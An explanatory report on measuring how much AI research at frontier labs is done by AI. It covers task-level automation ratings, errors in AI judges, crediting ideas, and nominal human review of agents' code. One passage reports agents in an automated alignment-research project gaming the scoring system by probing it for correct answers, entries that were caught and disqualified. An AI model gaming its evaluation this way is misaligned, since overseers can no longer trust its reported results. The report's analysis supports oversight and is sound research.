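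A trial should be easier to publish, because its main result is a few numbers: the speed-up, the confidence interval, the number of tasks in each group and the number dropped. A law could let the company redact descriptions of the tasks but not those numbers. It could also make the company agree to publication before the first task is randomly assigned, when neither side knows whether the result will be embarrassing.

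## Rating tasks one by one, and breaking results down by team

A company can also list the tasks that make up its research and judge how much of each one AI does. Unlike a randomized trial, this doesn't require anyone to work without AI. It measures AI's share of the work rather than how much AI speeds it up, but it can show whether AI helps with an experiment or runs it, which counts of code and agent-hours can't.

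### Epoch AI's task list

Economists who study automation usually break jobs down into tasks. For the United States they use O*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs. Its closest match to a researcher at a frontier developer is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The 15 tasks listed for that job are so broad that one of them, solving problems that involve hardware and software, covers almost everything an AI engineer does. In June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published a more detailed list of tasks for AI research alone, compiled by reading earlier work and brainstorming.

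The list has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which correspond to parts of the research cycle. The fourth category, "Run", covers running things, from training a model to offering it to the public. It has three subcategories: watching training and test runs to catch problems early, keeping large computing clusters healthy, and keeping models running reliably for their users. Epoch AI split a task whenever AI seemed likely to take over its parts at very different times. It tried to be especially precise about tasks that need "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about them.

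Epoch AI then rated each task from 0 to 5:

| Level | Name | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | "AI adds nothing" |
| 1 | Marginal | AI is occasionally handy for looking things up, brainstorming or polishing text, but the work and who does it stay the same |
| 2 | Assists | AI meaningfully speeds up or improves parts of the task; "human mostly drives and reviews everything" |
| 3 | Collaborates | AI does "large chunks under close human direction"; a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together |
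| 4 | Leads | AI does most of the task "from a high-level ask"; a person supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does the task "end to end with little or no human involvement" |

The ratings were Epoch AI's own estimates of how far current AI automated each task, so they didn't measure what happened at any particular company. Epoch AI called them "quite subjective" and asked readers to point out missing or badly described tasks. The post appeared in a newsletter that Epoch AI says gives only its authors' views.

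The list is also limited because it describes how people do research. People write memos to summarise their findings, but AI systems might not need to if they can share results another way. Epoch AI acknowledges that future systems could make progress in ways that look nothing like today's research, and the list would miss them.

The scale also combines how much of a task AI does with how closely a person directs it. People usually direct AI less closely when it does more of the task, but not always. If an agent writes an entire program while a researcher dictates each step, the task would be level 4 based on the amount of work but level 3 based on the close direction. The levels also only give an order, so the step from 2 to 3 may not equal the step from 3 to 4, and an average level would mean little.

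### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic used this scale to measure its own research and published the resulting index on 17 September 2026, days after Amodei called for leading AI companies to coordinate a slowdown. According to IT之家, Anthropic first sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and listed about 15,000 tasks in model development. It sorted these into a hierarchy of 542 groups, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how the tasks were done and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned levels on the scale.

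Suppose a training run crashes and a researcher asks an agent to find out why. The agent reads the logs, finds a faulty machine, writes a fix and restarts the run once the researcher approves. That would be level 4. The same repair would be level 3 if the researcher had told the agent which logs to read, worked out the cause from its summary and asked it to write a particular fix.

This method put the share of work that Claude led at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of August's work was at level 3 or above and none was at level 5, so over 64% was at exactly level 3 and less than 10% was below it.

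The step from "collaborates" to "leads" doesn't require AI to make more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take, although Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the step as a risk for that reason. An agent that repairs a crashed run "leads" the repair without deciding anything about the research. The ratings also don't measure ability, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) points out. People may keep tasks that Claude could do well and hand over tasks that it does badly.

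Anthropic describes the index as an early-stage tool and says AI companies have no common way of measuring how much AI research is done by AI systems. It also plans to let outside evaluators monitor the figures.

### Claude as worker, investigator and judge

Claude did much of the work, investigated how much of it AI had done, and judged the result. The judge is a separate model, so the investigator doesn't grade its own findings, but two versions of Claude could easily make the same mistakes. They might give Claude too much credit, for instance by treating a researcher's detailed instructions as a high-level request, or too little, for instance by mistaking text that someone pasted from a chat window for that person's own writing.

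The records may be a bigger source of error than the judge. Agents log nearly everything they do, whereas two researchers who decide over lunch to drop a project may leave one line in Slack, or nothing. A task list drawn from written records will probably miss more human work than AI work, which would make the estimate of AI's share too high.

People can check the judge by rating a random sample of tasks without seeing its answers. A better test than overall agreement is to count how many of the tasks that people put at level 4 the judge also puts there, and how many it puts at level 4 that people put at level 3, since the boundary between those levels determines the headline result. High overall agreement could be misleading because so much of the work is at level 3. A judge that gave every task a 3 would report that Claude led none of the work, yet it would agree with Anthropic's published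 ratings on more than 64% of the work and be within one level on more than 90%.

Mistakes at that boundary inflate the smaller group's share, even if the judge is equally likely to err in either direction, because the larger group has more work to misplace. If 72% of the work is truly at level 3 and 21% is at level 4, and the judge puts a tenth of each in the other level, it moves 7.2% of all the work up and 2.1% down. It then reports about 26% at level 4 instead of 21%.

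The February figure is some evidence that Anthropic's judge did better than this. If half of February's work was truly at level 3, a judge that wrongly rated a tenth of that half as level 4 would have put 5% of all work there, even if Claude had led nothing. The reported figure was under 1%. This argument fails if hardly any work had reached level 3 by February, if Anthropic used a different judge for that month, or if August's tasks were closer to the boundary and so harder to judge. Still, only a very large change in the judge's errors could produce a rise from under 1% to 26%, so most of the rise is probably real, even if the 26% is uncertain by several percentage points.

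A future rise would be harder to interpret if Anthropic replaced the judge with a newer model. Anthropic could address this by having the new judge rate the earlier months again. Using another company's model as a second judge, and hiding from both judges which AI did the work, would help reveal any favouritism.

### Where to draw the line

By the same set of ratings, AI did "over 90%" of the work if level 3 is enough, 26% if AI must lead, and none if it must work autonomously. Publishing the share at every level would keep a company from reporting only the figure that suits it, and would add just one line.

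The share of tasks above a fixed line can also jump when AI improves steadily. Suppose tasks form a bell curve when ranked by how independently AI does them. Raising the share above the line from 1% to 26% requires the whole curve to move up by 1.68 standard deviations. A second move of that size raises the share to 85%, and a third raises it to almost 100%. The gains are 25, 59 and 15 percentage points, although AI improved equally each time. A straight-line projection from Anthropic's 26% could therefore be badly wrong, and a sudden surge in the index would not by itself show that progress had accelerated.

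The line between levels 4 and 5 depends on whether human involvement amounts to more than a formality.

### A fixed list of tasks

Anthropic took its list of tasks from July's work but reported figures for February and August, which suggests that it rated the same list for both months. Statistical offices do something similar when they track the price of a fixed basket of goods. Using a fixed list makes the figures comparable across months, but the list gradually goes out of date.

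A commenter on Redwood Research's blog was too dismissive in calling the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, since who does the existing work still matters. But AI does change what work a company does, as the commenter pointed out, so a fixed list of tasks can overstate or understate AI's share. Suppose a company's list contains 100 equally large pieces of work, 26 of them led by AI, and the company adds 50 new pieces over the next six months. The fixed list still gives 26%. If people do all the new work, such as supervising agents, AI's true share falls to 26 out of 150, or 17%. If agents lead all of it, the share rises to 76 out of 150, or 51%.

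Tasks can also disappear. If ten of the tasks that people do become unnecessary, and the company drops them from the list, AI's share rises from 26% to 29% without AI taking over any more tasks. The company could instead count them as automated, on the grounds that AI made them unnecessary, and report 36%.

Updating the list about twice a year would limit these errors, provided the company rated one month with both the old and new lists and published both results.

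### How much each task counts

A share of "the work" also depends on how much weight each task gets. EconoTimes describes Anthropic's 26% as a share of the measured work and the figure of over 90% as a share of tasks. A share of work is the same as a share of tasks only if all tasks count equally. The hypothetical company below has four groups of tasks. The hours are how long each task would take a person without AI.

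| Group | Tasks | Hours per task | Total hours | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing failed tests | 600 | 1 | 600 | 4 |
| Writing experiment code | 300 | 4 | 1,200 | 3 |
| Analysing results | 90 | 10 | 900 | 3 |
| Choosing research projects | 10 | 30 | 300 | 2 |

AI leads one group in four (25%). It leads 600 of the 1,000 tasks (60%), but those tasks account for only 600 of the 3,000 hours (20%). All three percentages are valid measures of how much work AI leads.

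Weighting tasks by the hours people spend on them now would be a poor choice, because a task would count for less the more completely AI took it over. If agents cut the human time for each fix from an hour to six minutes, while the other work took as long as before, the fixes would account for 60 of 2,460 hours and AI's share would drop to 2.4%. Weighting by the hours each task would take without AI avoids this problem, but someone has to estimate those hours, which surveys and trials have shown to be difficult.

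Of Anthropic's 542 groups, 164 are broader groups that contain finer ones, so an average over all 542 would count some work more than once. The 378 finest groups contain about 40 tasks each on average, but their sizes must vary, so weighting them equally would give a rare task as much influence as a daily one.

Weighting tasks by time does not capture their importance. In the example, choosing research projects takes up a tenth of the hours but determines which projects the remaining hours go toward.

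### A total that rises while no team changes

A company-wide figure can rise even if every team uses AI exactly as before. In the next example, AI leads 60% of tasks in a team that runs the training clusters, 20% in a team that tries to make models more capable, and 10% in a safety team. The company starts a large training run between spring and autumn, so it has more cluster work and less of everything else.

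| Team | AI leads | Tasks in spring | Led by AI | Tasks in autumn | Led by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 60% | 100 | 60 | 400 | 240 |
| Capabilities | 20% | 500 | 100 | 400 | 80 |
| Safety | 10% | 400 | 40 | 200 | 20 |
| Whole company | | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 1,000 | 340 (34%) |

The total rises from 20% to 34% only because the company now does more of the kind of work that AI already led. The total could rise even if AI's share fell in every kind of work. For example, if the autumn shares were 55%, 18% and 8%, AI would lead 308 of the 1,000 tasks, or 31%.

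The company can separate the two effects by calculating what autumn's total would have been with spring's mix of work. That total is 20% in the first case, so nothing changed within the teams, and about 18% in the second, so AI's role shrank. Anthropic's fixed list should also hold the mix constant, provided the weights are fixed too, so a shift in the mix is unlikely to explain Anthropic's rise to 26%.

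But a regulator would also want to know how the mix changed, and a figure that removes those changes hides this. The safety team's work fell by half between spring and autumn, which neither the 20% nor the 34% figure shows. To disclose this, the company would have to publish each team's share together with the amount of work that team did.

### Which breakdowns matter

The most important division is between safety and capabilities research, which Chan and colleagues want companies to compare. In the example, the share of work that AI leads is twice as large in capabilities as in safety. If AI's help is about equally valuable in both, safety research will tend to fall behind. But a high share in safety could also be a concern, because it could mean that fewer people are examining the methods meant to keep AI under control.

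Separating engineering from decisions about direction would show whether AI has started to choose what its developers work on. The 26% might be almost entirely coding and repairs. A task list works better for this than OpenAI's sorting of its agents' output, because it can count a short decision as its own task. Epoch AI's finer tasks for research taste would make a good separate category, and a rise there from 2% to 10% would matter more than a similar rise in debugging.

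A third way to break down results is by stage of training. Post-training, which follows pre-training, shapes how a model behaves and improves particular skills. A company starts few large, expensive pre-training runs, while post-training involves many shorter experiments, often scored automatically. Agents can probably take over these shorter experiments sooner. Because the experiments also outnumber large pre-training runs, a combined figure that counts tasks may mostly reflect post-training. It could be high even if people still control every large pre-training run.

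Epoch AI considered organising its list by these stages but decided against it because tasks such as writing experiment code would have appeared several times and some work didn't fit any stage. Those are good reasons, but a company could still keep the list as it is and label each task by stage as well, with a separate label for work that serves several stages.

A company can divide the results only so finely. With 15,000 tasks, a figure of 26% would have a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points from random sampling alone. If the tasks are divided evenly among ten teams and six categories, each cell has 250 tasks and the margin grows to 5.4 points. The real margins are larger because tasks from the same project resemble one another, and larger still if the judge rates whole groups at once. Very fine breakdowns could also reveal a company's plans to its competitors. Three or four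 large divisions, published every time, would be enough for most purposes.

### Changing the rating without changing the work

The easiest way to raise a company's score is to divide tasks differently. If a researcher designs an experiment and an agent then builds it under close direction, runs it and plots the results, the whole experiment might count as one task at level 3. Split into ten tasks, it might become eight routine jobs at level 4, one at level 3 and the design at level 1. The share of tasks led by AI would then rise from zero to 80%. Merging the small jobs back into large tasks would lower the score again. Epoch AI's rule of splitting tasks whose parts AI would take over at different times makes the list more informative, but it also gives a company a lot of choice in how to divide the work.

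A company that wants a low score can also tell staff to give agents instructions in several short steps, so that people appear to direct the work closely, or choose records from teams that rarely use AI. A company that wants a high score can take most of its sample from the logs of coding agents. Outsiders could prevent some of this by drawing the sample themselves and setting the rules for splitting tasks before anyone rates them.

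### Safety's share of computing power

Anthropic also published a breakdown of its computing power for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety work used about 6% of the company's AI research and development compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

EconoTimes also reports that AI-driven research took about 12% of the same total that week. That figure could instead be safety's share of the compute that went to AI-driven research. If EconoTimes is right, adding the two percentages to get 18% would be a mistake, because AI can also drive safety research and the two may overlap. If the other reading is right, AI-driven research was twice as focused on safety as Anthropic's research overall, which would be more encouraging.

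Neither reading conflicts with the finding that Claude led 26% of the work, because one figure is a share of computing power and the other is a share of tasks. A single training run can use more computing power than thousands of small jobs, whoever starts it.

Anthropic warns that safety research generally needs much less compute than training frontier models, so the 6% doesn't directly represent the company's overall effort on safety, as IT之家 reports. A company could assign a third of its researchers to safety and still report a share that small. The figure is more useful for tracking one company over time, but a single week is a short sample. If safety work uses 6 units of compute every week, its share is 6% in a week when the company uses 100 units, and 15% in a week when a large run has finished and the company uses only 40. An average over several months would be much more informative.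 Anthropic expects its figures to shift if companies coordinate to slow development.

According to Wheatley, Anthropic regards compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. That is true of total compute, since chips are physical and use a lot of power, but the purpose of each job is harder to check. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies keep a database of all the compute they use, with the running time of each job, and separate capabilities research from everything else. In their illustration, capabilities research takes 66% of compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. A company under pressure to make that cut would have a strong reason to call as much of its research as possible "safety".

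Much research serves both safety and capabilities. A model that finds errors in other models' code can catch sabotage by an agent and also help the company build better products. Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of research compute in a week, 40 for safety alone and 60 for work with both purposes. Safety's share is 4% if the company counts the mixed work as capabilities, 7% if it splits that work evenly, and 10% if it counts it all as safety. Reporting mixed work as a separate category would let readers calculate all three figures.

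## Crediting ideas, experiment design and research decisions

Task ratings depend on written records, and those records are sparsest for planning and forming hypotheses, which are quick but vital parts of research. In *Automation of AI R&D*, the full report on the interviews with AI researchers, Owen (2024) found that communication within projects was mostly informal and that researchers often treated papers and documentation as an afterthought. A researcher might commit to a six-month project after two conversations and an afternoon's thought, and write down only the conclusion. Chan and colleagues point out that time-tracking software would miss thinking done outside the office. Counting the text that agents produce doesn't help much either, because stating a decision takes few words.

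Ideas also keep arising after a project starts. Owen describes how researchers respond to a bug or a strange result by guessing at causes and testing them, in a small research cycle inside the larger one. One interviewee doubted that automating this work would help, because writing out an experiment means "seeing all the decisions you have to make". When an agent writes the experiment instead, it decides what to compare, how often to repeat each run and which data to drop, and these choices end up in the code, where nobody labels them as decisions.

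Wen, Qiu and colleagues note in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents log every failed idea by default, while human researchers typically publish only what worked, so a count of recorded ideas would favour AI. But records can hide AI's influence too. If a researcher asks a chatbot which of two plans is better and recommends the one it chose in a memo, only her name appears on the memo.

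### Can a model choose a better next step?

Anthropic has tested whether Claude can choose the next step in an investigation better than its researchers did. It examined Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers were working on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked out 129 moments when a researcher's choice sent the session off course for a while. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

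Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the rise is barely statistically significant. Comparing the two models moment by moment would measure the rise more precisely.

Neither figure means that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher could have done better. The judge also knew that the detour had gone badly, which could make almost any alternative look good. To check whether the judge simply favoured Claude, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments when the researcher's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time, so it evidently did not simply favour Claude. But hindsight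 helped the researcher in these cases, since the judge could see that the move had worked.

Suppose every moment in a session belonged to one of these two groups, and the 20% applied to Mythos Preview. If a tenth of the moments were detours, the model would have the better idea about 24% of the time. It would have the better idea more than half the time only if detours made up over two-thirds of all moments. A model like that could still be valuable as a second opinion if the researcher could tell when to listen to it.

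The improvement between models is better evidence than either model's score, because both were tested on the same moments with the same hindsight. It also fits a result that Chan and colleagues cite, in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

However, the test measures ability and can't show who makes decisions in practice, since nobody acted on the model's suggestions. That depends on how often researchers ask for a model's opinion and follow it, so a worse model could make more of a company's research decisions than a better one. The researchers were also already working with Claude, so Claude may have suggested some of the detours that the test treats as the researcher's choice.

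Anthropic could use the same sessions to measure AI's actual influence by counting how often the person or the AI first proposed a change of direction, and how often the other accepted it. This would cover only investigations already under way, so measuring AI's influence on which projects the company starts or never considers would need a different method.

### Agents that designed every experiment

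*Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, April 2026) describes a project in which agents did more than suggest the next step. Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI safety called weak-to-strong supervision, which is how to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. This resembles the problem of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A method's score is the share of the performance gap it recovers, from 0% if the strong model does no better than its teacher to 100% if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers.

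Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents then worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, analysed the results and shared what they learned on a forum.

People chose the problem and the scoring rule. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using tools for examining a model's internal workings or changing the weight given to each piece of training data. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered just under 69% of the gap, almost three times as much as the researchers had. The hints therefore account for at least 28 of the 74 percentage points by which the agents beat the researchers, or more than a third of the gain. This estimate is rough because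 it compares one team of nine agents with another.

It is also unclear whether the hints helped because they were good ideas or just because they differed from one another. If only variety mattered, a program that handed out topics at random might have done as well, and the people would deserve less credit. Wen and colleagues think it debatable whether this kind of research needs taste or just diversity.

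People also decided which results to accept. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. Agents also extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks, but Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that used them. A list of who designed the experiments would omit the work of catching them.

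The project is weaker evidence about research in general, because Anthropic deliberately chose a problem with a single objective score. The agents' best method also worked on new data, recovering 94% of the gap in maths and 47% in coding. But Anthropic found no significant improvement when it tried one of their methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems. Anthropic described this in its announcement as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 78% of the gap, so the best method may not have been the one tested.

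Anthropic suggests that agents could make up for poor research taste by trying a very large number of ideas. Whether this works depends on how much each experiment costs. If one idea in 20 works and each test costs $100, finding a good idea costs $2,000 on average. If each test is a $10 million training run, the average rises to $200 million, and choosing the ideas matters far more than designing the tests.

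It can be unclear what counts as a new idea. In a follow-up project, Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, including sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Claude refined this technique by adjusting the model's internal activity while the model wrote those answers, which produced cleaner examples. One could credit the idea to the people who published the technique or to Claude, which improved it. Human researchers build on published work too, but a company that counted every one of these proposals as an AI idea would mostly be counting variations of the same technique.

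### A survey of high-stakes decisions

Since records miss so much, Chan and colleagues propose asking the people involved. Each time a company makes a major decision, such as launching a large training run, dividing computing power among teams or releasing a model, staff would tick every statement that applied:

- AI generated the initial options that people chose from.
- AI provided analysis that informed the decision.
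- AI drafted the memo or other documents.
- AI made recommendations that people adopted without significant changes.
- AI pointed out risks that changed the decision.

Staff would also rate how crucial AI was to the decision and describe how people had overseen it. A company could add these questions to the forms it already uses to approve training runs. The separate statements are useful because a single rating would not distinguish drafting a memo from choosing the options, which are very different kinds of influence.

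The survey's main weakness is that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations. This bias could easily change over time and distort the trend. Suppose AI makes the key recommendation in 60% of decisions every year. If half of the staff involved admit it one year and 90% admit it two years later, the reported share rises from 30% to 54%. Comparing a sample of answers with chat logs and early drafts would help reveal understatement.

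Forms attached to approvals would also miss decisions that need no approval, such as dropping an idea because a chatbot called it unpromising. The survey doesn't measure whether the decisions were good, so a company that let AI make many poor choices would look highly automated without making faster progress. The answers would reveal a lot about a company's strategy, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them confidentially, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry.

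### How inventors and scientists divide credit

Under US patent law, an inventor is someone who conceived the invention, meaning they formed a definite idea of the complete, working invention. Someone who only builds or tests it on another person's instructions is not an inventor. A measure of AI research also needs to separate ideas from execution. But only people can legally be inventors, and the test in the Patent Office's guidance on AI-assisted inventions is whether a person did the conceiving. A patent's list of inventors therefore can't show how much AI contributed.

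Many scientific journals ask authors to state who did what, using separate roles such as conceiving the study, designing the method and writing software. This suits projects that combine human and AI work, because a person and an AI can get credit for different parts.

Recent papers in theoretical computer science go further and describe AI's part in the authors' own words. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, November 2026) solved a decades-old problem about finding the links with the lowest total weight that connect all the points in a network. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" with "minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers checked the work, then simplified and clarified it.

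Other papers from the same month divide the work differently. For *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 found an initial algorithm and a proof that the problem is hard, and the authors simplified the algorithm and replaced one of its components. For *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams--Tutte Theorem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra suggested that a stronger result than the authors' own was possible and offered an approach, but the authors built a proof with a substantially different structure. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) reports that its ideas were developed "through discussions with" the same model. Readers can't tell from that description what percentage of the ideas came from the model, and the authors might not be able to either.

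These statements are only a few sentences long, but readers learn more from them than they would from a percentage. They also show that some researchers will credit AI with their best ideas, so people don't always understate its role. But the authors still get their names on a notable result, and a manager has less to gain from admitting that AI chose the team's next project.

Even counting the ideas can be difficult. Scientific American reports that two separate papers submitted on the same day proved the same result, and that both credited GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. Each paper had an author who had heard the question posed at the Simons Institute earlier that month. Counting papers would give two AI contributions, but the model may have produced essentially the same idea for everyone who asked.

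### One hypothesis, three rules

Suppose a researcher asks an agent why a new version of sparse attention does badly on long documents. The agent proposes ten hypotheses, and she picks the fourth, that the model loses track of how each document begins. The agent then works out that her planned test would take two weeks, and redesigns it to use a smaller model and a different comparison.

Suppose 60 of the company's 100 projects go this way. In the other 40, a researcher proposes and chooses the hypothesis, and an agent designs the test.

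| Rule | AI's share of this project | AI's share of all 100 projects |
|---|---|---|
| Credit whoever proposed the hypothesis | 100% | 60% |
| Credit whoever chose it | 0% | 0% |
| Credit proposal, choice and design equally | 67% | 53% |

The rule that credits the proposer resembles the patent rule, except that it allows AI to receive credit. It suits someone who wants to know where new ideas come from. Someone worried about human control would look at who made the choice, though that is informative only if the person really considered the alternatives. Dividing credit equally among the three steps is a compromise, but there is no strong reason to treat them as equally important. If the company also counted asking the original question as a step, AI's share would fall to 50% for this project and 40% overall.

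The redesign complicates all three rules. A smaller model may not lose track of a document in the same way, so the new experiment might test a different hypothesis from the one the researcher picked. If so, the agent chose what to test, and under the second rule AI gets 100% of the credit for the project instead of 0%.

How much credit the researcher's choice deserves also depends on what would have happened without her. If one of the ten hypotheses is right, a researcher who picks it half the time does 40 percentage points better than a random pick. But if the agent's own favourite would have been right 45% of the time, she adds only five points to what the agent would have achieved alone. A company could estimate this difference by having agents save a ranking, hidden from the researcher, before she chooses, and by occasionally testing hypotheses that nobody picked.

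A company that wanted a high figure under the first rule could have an agent list ideas at the start of every project, so that many ideas staff would have had anyway appeared on the agent's list first. A company that wanted a low figure could have researchers reword the agent's hypotheses before entering them in the project record, or argue that whoever asked the question deserves the credit for every answer. Both tactics would be harder if companies had to keep the original conversations for a sample of projects and report separately who asked the question, who proposed the hypothesis, who chose it, who designed the test and who accepted the result.

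## When human review is only nominal

A record of who accepted a result doesn't show how closely that person looked at it. The reviewer may have spent two hours testing an agent's work, or may have clicked "approve" after reading only its title. The second case is nominal review, which is human approval that a company records but that involves too little scrutiny to change the result.

Nominal review can make a company look far less automated than it is. Suppose agents complete 40 of a company's 100 research tasks without anyone checking the results. The accurate figure for autonomous work is 40%. If the company adds an approval button and staff spend five seconds pressing it for each of those tasks, about three minutes in total, it can call all 40 supervised and report 0%.

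### Where current definitions allow it

Approving an AI's work with a five-second click fits both of the top two levels on Epoch AI's scale, since a person "approves outputs" at level 4 and may still be slightly involved at level 5. Anthropic's index put none of the company's work at level 5, but people there also approve code changes. If the Claude model that assigned the levels treated every approval as supervision, no merged code could have reached level 5, however little attention the reviewer gave it.

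Google's descriptions of its review process also don't set a minimum amount of scrutiny. Pichai described the company's AI-generated code as "reviewed and accepted" by engineers, and Google uses the phrase "reviewed and approved" on a page about how its employees use AI. Google still counts approved code as AI-generated, so approval doesn't lower its share of AI-generated code. But if a law limited only "unreviewed" AI code, the limit wouldn't apply to any of Google's.

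Chan and colleagues warn that one company may count a quick glance as review while another counts only a detailed audit, which would make their figures hard to compare.

### Anthropic's review bottleneck

Agents write so much code that it has become harder to review well. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck. Customers had told the company the same, and said that many changes got "skims rather than deep reads".

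Anthropic responded by introducing an automated reviewer. When someone proposes a code change, a team of Claude agents looks for bugs in parallel, filters out false alarms and ranks the remaining bugs by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes on average. In one case, the reviewer found that a one-line change would have stopped a service from authenticating its users. The engineer said they wouldn't have caught the bug.

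The share of Anthropic's code changes that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company introduced its AI code review tool. The tool's agents presumably wrote most of the additional comments, so the rise isn't evidence that people read the code more closely. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the tool's findings as incorrect, which suggests that it is accurate, but busy engineers might also accept findings without checking them. Anthropic sells the tool, so it benefits if these numbers look good.

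Anthropic also tested the automated reviewer on bugs that had caused past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. The company's existing checks had missed all of these bugs. If the reviewer had checked every change, it would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users. It would have missed the rest, so it can't simply replace the other checks.

An AI reviewer does not necessarily make the human reviewer more effective. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews redirected expert developers' attention. The developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time.

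### How closely people check agents' changes

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined public GitHub records of 33,596 changes that AI agents had proposed to popular repositories. It found no recorded review for 61% of the changes and reviews only by other agents for another 23%, so a person visibly took part in 16%. The records may miss people who read and approved a change without leaving a comment.

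The low figure may also be due more to the repositories than to how people treat agents. In repositories with changes from both agents and people, people took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the human ones. But about 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on changes by people. Measuring scrutiny by counting human comments would include those instructions.

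*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of merged agent changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards the human baseline of about 14% by early 2026. However, for 40% of agents' changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. A disclosure rule would have to settle whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer, in which case agents' changes get more independent review than people's, or as the author, in which case they get less.

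Reviewers may also become less careful with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' changes in early and mid-2025. Their approval rate rose from 28% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written changes in the same repositories fell over those months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

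Approvals may have risen because the agents improved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality. Approval depended more on a reviewer's experience than on the date, which counts somewhat against this explanation. The researchers favour habituation because comments fell as approvals rose, but this evidence is weaker than it seems, since better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on.

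Other studies found no loss of care. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) describes an eye-tracking experiment in which 32 participants spent longer reviewing code labelled as AI-written than unlabelled code, and were equally thorough with both. People may read more carefully when a device is tracking their eyes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. The extra rounds could reflect closer scrutiny or worse code.

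### Two hours or ten minutes

Simple arithmetic can show when a company's approvals are implausibly fast. Suppose each engineer used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800, the same eightfold rise that Anthropic reports, and a colleague must read every line at a careful pace of 400 lines an hour. Review then takes each engineer an average of two hours a day, up from 15 minutes. The 100 lines and the reading speed are assumptions.

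If the company's logs show ten minutes of review a day, its engineers are either reading 4,800 lines an hour, 12 times the assumed speed, or carefully reading only 67 of the 800 lines. The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact speed:

| Careful reading speed | Time needed for 800 lines | Share covered in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 200 lines an hour | 4 hours | 4% |
| 400 lines an hour | 2 hours | 8% |
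| 800 lines an hour | 1 hour | 17% |

A short logged review time doesn't prove that the review was nominal. If 600 lines of an 800-line change only rename something throughout the codebase, the reviewer can check those at a glance and read the other 200 in half an hour. The reviewer may also have watched the agent write the code. A large gap between the size of a change and its logged review time is a reason to examine a sample of the reviews.

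One team at OpenAI has published enough data to repeat this calculation with real output. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how agents wrote a software product of about a million lines in five months, in roughly 1,500 changes averaging 667 lines each. At the team's rate of 3.5 changes per engineer per day, each engineer would have had to read about 2,300 lines a day, which would take nearly six hours at 400 lines an hour. The team did not attempt this, but made human review optional and had agents do almost all of the reviewing.

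### A precedent in data protection law

Regulators have already had to distinguish real human involvement from a formality. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts "solely automated" decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If any signature counted as human involvement, an employer could avoid the restriction by having a clerk sign every computer-generated rejection.

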